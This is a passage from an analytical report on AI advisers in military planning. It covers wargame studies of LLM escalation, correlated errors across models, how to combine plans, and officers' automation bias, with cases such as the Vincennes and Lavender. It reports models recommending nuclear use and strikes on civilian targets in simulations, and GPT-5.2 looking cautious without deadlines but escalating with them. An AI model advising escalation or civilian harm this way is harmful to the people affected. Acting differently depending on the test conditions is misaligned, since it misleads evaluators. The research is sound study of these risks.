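| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Accepted harm also grew as the conflict went on. The next table shows the expected civilian casualties per civilian or dual-use strike.

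| Model | Turns 1–4 | Turns 5–9 | Turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 24.9 | 22.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 13.4 | 21.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 12.5 | 17.0 | 23.3 |
| All three | 16.5 | 20.5 | 27.7 |

The choice of model mattered more than the region. Drinkall infers that a force that chooses a model also chooses a level of legal and moral risk.

Six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns can take 252 actions per simulation. If they chose at random from the list, they would strike about 42 civilian targets, so even Llama 3.1 avoided such targets far more than chance would, though even one deliberate strike on a hospital is unacceptable. Drinkall notes that half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence, and that no human officers played the same scenario. The rise over time may also be partly due to copies of the same model retaliating against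 each other. A model advising one side against a human enemy could behave differently.

### Opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) describes 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move and announced an intention. They then simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which could differ from what they had announced. The software occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and told only the side that had made the choice.

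| Model | Made nuclear threats or displays | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 sides, counting both sides when it played itself, so GPT-5.2's 14% for all-out war represents two cases. Both were accidents in which the software escalated a choice that was already extreme, while Gemini's single case was deliberate.

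GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and won none against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other scenario details. Still, GPT-5.2 would have looked cautious in a test without deadlines.

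No model ever picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for models to choose, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that under the rules every game ended with a winner, so a player trying to win had little reason to concede. Real governments sometimes accept a loss because another war, an election or an ally matters more. Park and colleagues read crisis simulations of this kind differently, citing them as evidence that models can do the strategic reasoning an automated planner needs.

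In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that the language a model reasons in can reverse its choice. Nine models advised a fictional nation on the last move of a game in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the other side could not retaliate. When the nation was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 53% to 13%. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, recommended a launch in most or all runs in every language.

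Touchent told Claude Sonnet to write out its analysis in English or Japanese, to separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the reasoning's language. With an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. The Japanese analyses often mentioned a "moral cost" that the prompt did not. Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on the victims, which would fit the idea that a prompt changes how much weight the model gives each group of authors. The results can also depend on wording in general, since adding the instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%.

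Models look milder in exercises designed for teaching. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1, the same briefings and options that American graduate students had received in four crisis simulations, which covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. The models matched the students' choices in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Every model chose more severe actions in the second round, but the students escalated too. The models mostly justified their choices with stability, cooperation and lower risk, and rarely reasoned about how to beat an adversary, so a model can recommend more forceful action while giving a reassuring explanation.

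### A preferred way of thinking about operations

All these tests measure which option a model picks from a prepared list, but a leaning can also affect which options get onto the list. In *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sookermany and Slensvik (2026), who teach at the Norwegian Defence Command and Staff College, argue that current AI tools favour one tradition of operational thinking over others.

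The favoured tradition is the Anglo-American search for the enemy's centre of gravity, the source of strength on which everything else depends. Planners break the enemy down into capabilities, requirements and vulnerabilities to find the decisive point to attack. In German military thought, a commander instead creates the main effort, or *Schwerpunkt*, by judging the moment, while subordinates act on their own initiative. In Soviet operational art, commanders try to wear down the enemy's whole system through simultaneous and successive blows in depth. Sookermany and Slensvik add that Chinese thinking about "systems destruction" has its own assumptions, so planners searching for one decisive point may identify something that matters little to a Chinese commander.

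For the brigade at the river, a planner using centre-of-gravity analysis might conclude that the enemy's defence depends on the tank reserve 40 kilometres away, and that the reserve depends on a fuel depot. The planner would then propose destroying the depot. A commander in the German tradition might probe both the bridge and the road to the battalion, then commit the main force wherever the enemy gave way. A Soviet-style planner would hit the bridge defences, the reserve and the supply routes together and keep up the pressure for days. If a staff compared three versions of the depot plan, all three courses of action would rely on the same idea of how to win.

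According to Sookermany and Slensvik, AI fits the first tradition because pattern recognition, network maps and predictive models also break a problem into parts. Timing and improvisation are harder to put into data. As planners get used to what the software displays well, they may stop practising the rest. A tradition can enter a system before any model runs. For example, the design by Park and colleagues builds on doctrine that describes manoeuvre as striking the enemy's centre of gravity and vulnerabilities by surprise.

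The evidence for the argument is thin. Sookermany and Slensvik draw on their teaching, where student teams that followed standard templates quickly converged on similar plans, while teams that spent longer on the problem reached markedly different conclusions. That shows how templates affect students, whether or not they use AI. A language model was presumably trained on plenty of text about German and Soviet operations and could write a plan in either style if asked. The argument is stronger for systems whose developers have built one planning template into the prompts and the display. Researchers could test the argument by giving models an open planning problem many times and having officers who don't know the source sort the plans by tradition.

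### Would a real staff get the same advice?

The main objection to all this evidence is that a model's choices in a simulation may not predict the advice it gives to a real staff. The best support for this objection comes from comparing GPT-5.2's behavior across tests.

| Test | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Board game in which a launch guarantees victory | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |
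| Payne, with a deadline | National leader in a long crisis | Used tactical nuclear weapons in every game |
| Payne, without a deadline | National leader in a long crisis | Used them in 17% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser choosing one of five responses | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

No single leaning towards nuclear war explains a range from under 2% to 100%. Launching won Touchent's game under its rules, and Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win, so a model that launched may only have been choosing the winning move. Touchent used a game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. An officer who asked directly might also get a refusal.

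Fixed answer options distort the results too. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "none of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 19% of crisis answers and 39% of the others. In the arms control scenarios, where the only original options were to cooperate or not, they chose it 14 times out of 24, and every time they proposed cooperation with conditions. In the main test, GLM and Gemini had declined to cooperate about 70% of the time. Part of that apparent hostility to arms control may have arisen because the options did not include conditional cooperation, which a diplomat would probably choose.

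The objection applies equally to reassuring results, since restrained answers on a benchmark don't show that a model will give restrained advice. The sensitivity to wording and context is itself a finding that matters to a headquarters, where each officer types a different prompt and the situation changes daily. Jensen and colleagues also defend multiple choice, arguing that commanders too choose among a few prepared courses of action.

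A headquarters would learn more from testing its own system with the documents and standing instructions its officers use, because these can change a model's leanings as much as switching models can. Jensen and colleagues recommend such tests and collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios. Their benchmark has no human answers yet, so nobody can say whether a model that recommends a nuclear threat in a fifth of crises is more aggressive than the officers it would advise.

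## What is gained by asking several models

GenAI.mil offers officers models from several companies, so an officer who doubts one model's answer can ask two others. If all three predict that the enemy reserve will stay put, the officer will probably feel more confident than after one reply. Whether that confidence is justified depends on how likely the models were to make the same mistake.

### Why three advisers can beat one

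In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved the first jury theorem. Suppose a group votes between two answers, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is then right more often than any single member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

If three advisers are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with a probability of 0.7³, or 0.343, and exactly two are right with a probability of 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such advisers the figure is 83.7%, and with nine it is 90.1%. When the advisers are usually wrong, the majority is less accurate than its members. If three advisers are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

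The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) stresses that these theorems apply only where an answer can be correct or incorrect. They can cover a vote on whether the reserve will move, but not one on whether the bridge matters more than the battalion, unless a fact makes one priority correct.

The entry also explains that independence is rare, because advisers who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes if they have read the same reports or learned the same concepts. Suppose the brigade's reports are sound on 80% of days, and on those days each adviser is right 80% of the time. On the other 20%, the enemy has put out decoys, and each adviser is right only 30% of the time. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of three is right 76.0% of the time, instead of the 78.4% expected if their mistakes were independent. With more advisers,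 the figure never passes 81% and settles at 80%, because a very large group is almost always right on ordinary days and almost always wrong on decoy days.

### The effective number of advisers

Staffs often want a number, such as how many hours the reserve needs to reach the river, rather than a vote. They can average several estimates, and the gain again depends on correlated errors, the tendency of advisers to be wrong on the same questions in the same way. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

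To find that smaller number, suppose n advisers are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always rise and fall together. The variance of the average, a measure of its spread around the truth, is then:

variance of one estimate × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As *Decision System Engineering* (2026) explains, the part divided by n shrinks as advisers join, but the ρ in front of it stays. With independent advisers, the variance would simply be that of one estimate divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of advisers:

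n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The last column of the table assumes that one adviser's estimate is typically 4 hours off.

| Correlation of errors | Three advisers are worth | Nine advisers are worth | Most that any number can be worth | Typical error when three are averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | no limit | 2.3 hours |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5 | 2.7 hours |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 hours |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.7 hours |

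The formula leaves out any constant bias. If every model's estimate omits the two hours it takes to load tanks onto transporters, their average will be two hours too short.

Human advisers' opinions overlap too. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, ten similar experts may provide no more information than two or three independent ones. In the formula, ten experts with a correlation of one third are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones. Officers who attended the same schools and heard the same briefing may well be that similar.

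### How alike the models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison, covering more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking among the three wrong options at random would produce a match a third of the time, though some matching above that is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A headquarters that buys the best model from each supplier may therefore get models that tend to make the same mistakes.

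Forecasts are closer to the question about the enemy reserve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors, measured as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit for any number of such models. The correlation barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

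Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between people's errors at 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people worth between 1.9 and 2.5 independent ones. The real gap between people and models is probably smaller, because the outcome enters every forecaster's error. Under Spiro's method, two people who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1, whatever their reasons. Spiro did not measure individual people on the same 568 questions. The site's combined human forecast was far more accurate than the best model, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161, but the people could follow the news while the models got only the question and some background.

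In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a larger panel on a simpler task. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. The formula behind the 2.18 figure describes averages rather than votes, so Kohli also simulated nine independent judges with the same individual error rates. Their majority was right about 94% of the time.

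Kohli's most useful result for a staff is the error rate when all nine models agreed. They were wrong on 9.1% of those 319 pairs, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Telling the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, with a correlation of 0.46. The test counted as right whatever answer most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the errors were minority opinions. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent judges.

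### Right answers that a vote loses

A majority vote can be wrong even when at least one model chooses the right answer. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions in a test published in October. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

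Some of the hardest questions depended on a document that the researchers had not supplied, or on a court ruling too recent to be in the models' training data. A brigade could cause the same kind of shared failure by asking five models about the enemy reserve without giving any of them that morning's drone report.

The average correlation between pairs of models doesn't show how often the whole group will fail. In this invented example, two panels of three models each answer four questions.

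| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is wrong on | questions 1 and 2 | questions 1 and 2 |
| Model B is wrong on | questions 1 and 3 | questions 1 and 3 |
| Model C is wrong on | questions 1 and 4 | questions 2 and 3 |
| At least one model is right on | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The majority is right on | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Every model is wrong half the time, and every pair shares exactly one error, so the correlations are the same in both panels. In Panel 1, all the models are sometimes wrong at once. In Panel 2, at least one model is right on every question, but the right answer usually loses the vote.

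*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and measures how often 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all fail on the same problem. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote or other method of picking one of their answers could score above 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, which left room for improvement, but only for someone who knew which model to believe on each problem. In a smaller pool of 15 models, Chen tested four kinds of software that choose which model to ask, and none reliably beat always using the best one.

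The form of the question also mattered. When Chen asked 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, each was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen asked for written answers instead, all the models got the same ten questions (12.7%) wrong. Staff officers mostly ask open questions, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often all their models will get a question wrong.

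Voting is also less accurate than using a good model alone when its partners are weaker. Across the 455 possible trios from the pool of 15 models, the majority answer scored on average 10 percentage points below the trio's best member on a hard set of questions and 2 points below on an easier set.

However, researchers can identify the best model because they have the answer key. In the Colombian test, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so someone picking a model at random would probably have done worse than the vote. A staff with no record of how well each model answers the kinds of questions the staff asks has some reason to consult several, though testing them on past questions would be better.

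### When combining helps

Combining models works best when they are about equally good and fail on different questions. Chen compared three different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best of them, and the mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding about people, that averaging one person's repeated guesses helps less than averaging guesses from different people.

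Choosing models from different companies is only a rough way to get different errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. This resembles an officer checking one model with another, where the danger is that both accept a false claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity, that share rose slightly.

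How often two models make the same mistake depends on their accuracy as well as on the correlation between their errors, ρ. If each accepts a fraction p of false claims, the probability that both accept the same false claim is p² + ρ × p(1 − p). With p at 20%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and halving p to 10% reduces it to 4.2%. A more accurate checker can therefore be more useful than one whose errors are less correlated with the other model's.

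A better way to pick different models may be to compare how they write. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how well a file compressor could shorten two models' answers together. They assumed that answers with more shared structure come from more similar processes. From 38 models, they chose groups of five that differed as much as possible on this measure. Under majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. Because the comparison was between groups, it doesn't show that five models beat the best single model.

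Giving advisers different evidence can help even if they are all copies of the same model. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, had copies of one model forecast the answers to questions from prediction markets. Every copy read the half of the documents that seemed most relevant, plus a private share of the rest. The copies then exchanged arguments and supporting documents but not their probabilities, because seeing another copy's probability can sway a forecast without providing a reason for the change. The final forecasts had Brier scores 13% better than the strongest rival method on one set of questions and 18% better on another. The 18% is the cleaner result because the researchers had tuned a final correction on the first set.

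When every copy of the model read the same documents, most of the gain from discussion disappeared. On one question, all the copies relied on the same misleading document, and their Brier score was 0.46. When the evidence was divided among the copies, one kept an independent reading and persuaded the others to correct their answers, and the score was 0.07.

A military staff already divides evidence this way. One model could read the intelligence reports and another the supply records, and an officer could then compare their answers. But the models' evidence has to come from different original sources. If four reports about the enemy reserve all rest on one drone flight, giving each report to a different model only makes one observation look like four.

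### Why plans are harder to combine than facts

A plan is a set of connected judgments, and the majority view on each part can contradict the majority view on the whole plan. Suppose a brigade should attack at dawn only if its fuel convoy will arrive in time and the enemy reserve will stay where it is. Three advisers accept this rule but disagree about the facts.

| | Will the fuel arrive? | Will the reserve stay put? | Attack at dawn? |
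|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Adviser 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Adviser 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each adviser is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition for the attack while a majority rejects the attack itself. This happens because the majorities for the two conditions are made up of different advisers, and only Adviser 3 belongs to both. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts where several judges vote on a verdict and on the findings that support it.

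The attack would go ahead if the staff voted on the two conditions and applied the rule, but not if they voted only on the attack. Suppose each adviser is right about each condition 70% of the time, independently. When both conditions hold, voting on the conditions approves the attack 61% of the time, and voting on the attack approves it 48.5% of the time. When only one holds, so that the attack would be a mistake, the approval rates are 17% and 11%. Voting on the conditions therefore approves more good attacks but also more bad ones. The commander should decide how to balance those errors, since that is a judgment about risk.

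List and Pettit prove that no procedure can always produce a consistent set of group judgments while meeting three conditions: it must handle any combination of consistent individual views, count every member equally and treat every proposition in the same way. A group can avoid inconsistency by giving up one of these conditions, for instance by letting the votes on the premises override the vote on the conclusion.

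They also give a case with three premises in which a majority accepts each premise although every member rejects the conclusion. Something similar can happen when a staff builds a plan from the most popular parts of several others. Here three advisers propose ways to cross the river:

| | When? | Bombard the far bank first? | Who crosses first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | Night | No | Infantry in boats |
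| Adviser 2 | Night | Yes | Tanks over the bridge |
| Adviser 3 | Day | Yes | Infantry in boats |
| Most popular choice | **Night** | **Yes** | **Infantry in boats** |

Adviser 1 relies on surprise. Adviser 2 gives up surprise but sends tanks that can survive the enemy's fire. Adviser 3 sends infantry by day because the brigade's supporting aircraft can't find targets in the dark. The combined plan wakes the defenders with a bombardment and then sends infantry across in boats at night, without tanks or air support. Each part of this plan had the support of two of the three advisers, but none of them would defend the plan as a whole.

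Averaging can fail in the same way. It gives a plausible result for two estimates of the reserve's travel time, but the point halfway between two good crossing sites may be on a cliff.

A language model asked to combine the strengths of the three drafts could easily write the night crossing in smooth, confident prose. This incoherent mixture would be harder to spot than one produced by a vote, because each draft already blends many authors' views and the merged text may not show which adviser supplied which part. Voting on whole plans avoids such a mixture, but here each plan would get one vote. The commander would do better to see all three plans intact, with each adviser's objections to the other two.

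## When officers follow machine advice and when they reject it

Officers can accept bad machine advice or reject good advice. Researchers have studied both mistakes, mostly by asking people to judge something on a screen. Experiments with soldiers and cadets suggest that they tend more towards caution than blind trust, but the best-known reports from a real war describe operators approving AI-suggested targets within seconds.

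### Two separate mistakes

Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong (an error of commission) or failing to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). For example, an engineer officer would make an error of commission by accepting a planning assistant's answer that a bridge will carry tanks, although a report on the desk gives a weight limit too low for them. If the assistant's list of risks left out the weight limit and the officer therefore never looked it up, that would be an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder to notice because there is no false statement to check.

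Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is right or more reliable than the alternative. An officer can show less of it without showing more automation bias, and vice versa, because willingness to take advice is different from the ability to tell good advice from bad. In this invented example, four officers each receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

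| Officer | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Right advice rejected (of 80) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Tosses a coin | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Checks carefully | 2 | 4 | 94 |

A careful officer seldom follows machine advice when it is wrong (automation bias) or rejects it when it is right (algorithm aversion). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also argue in *What is Human in Judgment?* that a lack of bias need not produce aversion. They add that high bias requires low aversion, but an officer who tosses a coin to decide whether to follow the advice will often accept bad advice and reject good advice, and so show a lot of both.

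### The Vincennes and the Patriot

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), written by the director of the US Navy's history office, recounts that the ship's radar showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting only a civilian identification code. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, believed that an F-14 fighter was descending to attack them.

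Kahn and colleagues treat the downing of the Iran Air flight as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the answer. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports a narrower version. It found that Aegis had collected accurate data, but that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft. The crew therefore acted against correct readings of altitude and transponder code, not against an identification by Aegis.

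The machine also contributed to their mistake. According to Cox, an operator picked up a military code, probably from an F-14 on the ground at the same airport, and attached it to the airliner. Later the captain asked about the contact by its original track number. The computer had since given that number to a US Navy jet that was descending, so the reply described the jet instead of the airliner. After the investigation, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the ship's large displays could show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

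The Stanley Center gives the opposite account, in which Aegis misidentified the airliner and the crew trusted it too much. The investigation's description of what Aegis could do counts against that account. However, the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, did rely too much on the system. He had correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner, but Cox writes that he kept this to himself because he assumed the Aegis radar gave the Vincennes a better picture.

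Over-reliance is clearer in the case of the Patriot air defence system. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures in Patriot's automatic tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The units routinely left the system on its automatic settings. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic (Breaking Defense, 2017).

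### Cadets and civilians

Accidents don't show how often things go wrong, so Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022 to measure this, and published the results in a journal in 2024. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

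Horowitz and Kahn measured people's AI background by their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people in the middle of the range and fell to 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot have learned when to question it. However, they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the rates show how easily advice swayed people and only partly measure bias.

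In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. For comparison, they used 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. By the researchers' count, the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the civilians in 45.1%.

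These percentages depend on which trials are counted. The experiment had nine roughly equally likely conditions, four of which involved AI advice. With five easy rounds each, 236 cadets should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice, and 702 civilians about 1,560. The published totals are 516 and 1,592, so they seem to include every easy trial with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Only about half of those trials gave wrong advice, so participants who received wrong advice followed it about twice as often as the headline figures suggest.

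| Trials in the total | Cadets who followed wrong advice | Civilians who followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All easy trials with AI advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Only trials with wrong advice, if these were half | 20 of 258 (7.8%) | 143 of 796 (18.0%) |
| Only trials with wrong advice, after regression | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, used only the trials with wrong advice, which is why its figures are about twice as high. It also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI, and trust in AI. The cadets still did better, which makes this the study's firmest result.

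The 45% figure for rejecting correct advice is much less reliable. If the advice was correct in half the trials, participants rejected correct advice about nine times in ten, which is hard to believe. More likely, many participants had already given the correct answer, the advice agreed with it, and Kahn and colleagues counted the unchanged answer as a rejection. They say they counted only advice that contradicted the first answer, but their totals are too large for that.

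This could hide a difference between the groups. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and civilians 52%, barely better than guessing. If their first answers in the easy rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets rejected correct advice that contradicted them about half the time (30 of 59) and civilians about four-fifths of the time (304 of 382). These are rough estimates, because the practice rounds had no time limit. Still, the cadets may have been better at accepting good advice as well as at rejecting bad advice.

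Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' resistance to wrong advice. The experiment can't establish this, and AI background had no detectable effect in the regression. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits but less likely to think it was more accurate than people, which may be a healthy combination.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing. The researchers interpret this as good calibration, although both kinds of adviser were right only about half the time. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference in either group. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to take advice.

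The study has other limits. Cadets are not serving officers, and Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The surveys were three years apart, and many people first used a chatbot in between, though the researchers doubt that this changed the average person much. The task was a simple visual comparison, and the advice was a line of text. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation, so the study couldn't detect errors of omission.

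### Strikes that would harm civilians

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, came closer to a combat decision. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a realistic replica of an AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who considered strikes based on intelligence from either AI or human analysts.

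Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from AI. The preference was strongest when a strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and civilian property. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In the second experiment, they added information about the basis for each recommendation, which according to Shereshevsky removed the gap between AI and human sources. A reader who summarised the paper in a comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes the added information as three items of source data.

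The result shows that personnel trusted the AI less than they trusted human analysts. Whether they were wrong depends on which source was more accurate, which approval rates don't measure. The researchers also report that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. To be useful, an explanation has to help people reject wrong targets as well as accept right ones, because raising approval of both equally only makes people more willing to strike.

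According to the same reader's summary, men, political conservatives and participants with a stronger desire for revenge approved more strikes. An officer who reviews a recommendation therefore adds their own opinions to those already in the system.

### Labels that made no difference

Soldiers may also ignore a machine. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports simulations from 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee controlled a remote gun with a mouse and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone approached friendly soldiers. The trainees could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels imitating object-recognition software, and some of these labels were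 wrong.

Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the correct decision. The trainees did make mistakes that right labels could have prevented. In one set of clips, they wrongly shot a stranger carrying a camera far more often than they made a mistake about a stranger carrying a rifle.

The researchers' warning that labels could be wrong may have led the trainees to ignore all of the labels. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, especially in the lower-resolution clips, where the estimates were less precise. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer account of the same work by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see.

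### The dispute over Lavender

Reports from Gaza describe personnel following machine advice with little checking. Lavender is an Israeli system that searches intelligence data for suspected militants. An investigation by +972 Magazine, summarised in Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*, reported that the military had used it to select over 30,000 targets with minimal human input. Personnel reportedly disregarded its false positive rate of 10%. *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security, puts the number of targets above 37,000 and mentions reports that many operators approved a suggestion in as little as 20 seconds. If the 10% rate held throughout, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake.

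The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this account. In a statement carried by Today in the Markets, they called the system a database that analysts used to verify targets, and said their procedures require an individual assessment of each one. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept.

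RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* urges similar caution about Habsora, a related system also known as the Gospel, because so little information is public. The IDF says it aims for a complete match between Habsora's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike. This would be a real check if the analyst reached a conclusion before seeing the machine's answer, and a much weaker one otherwise.

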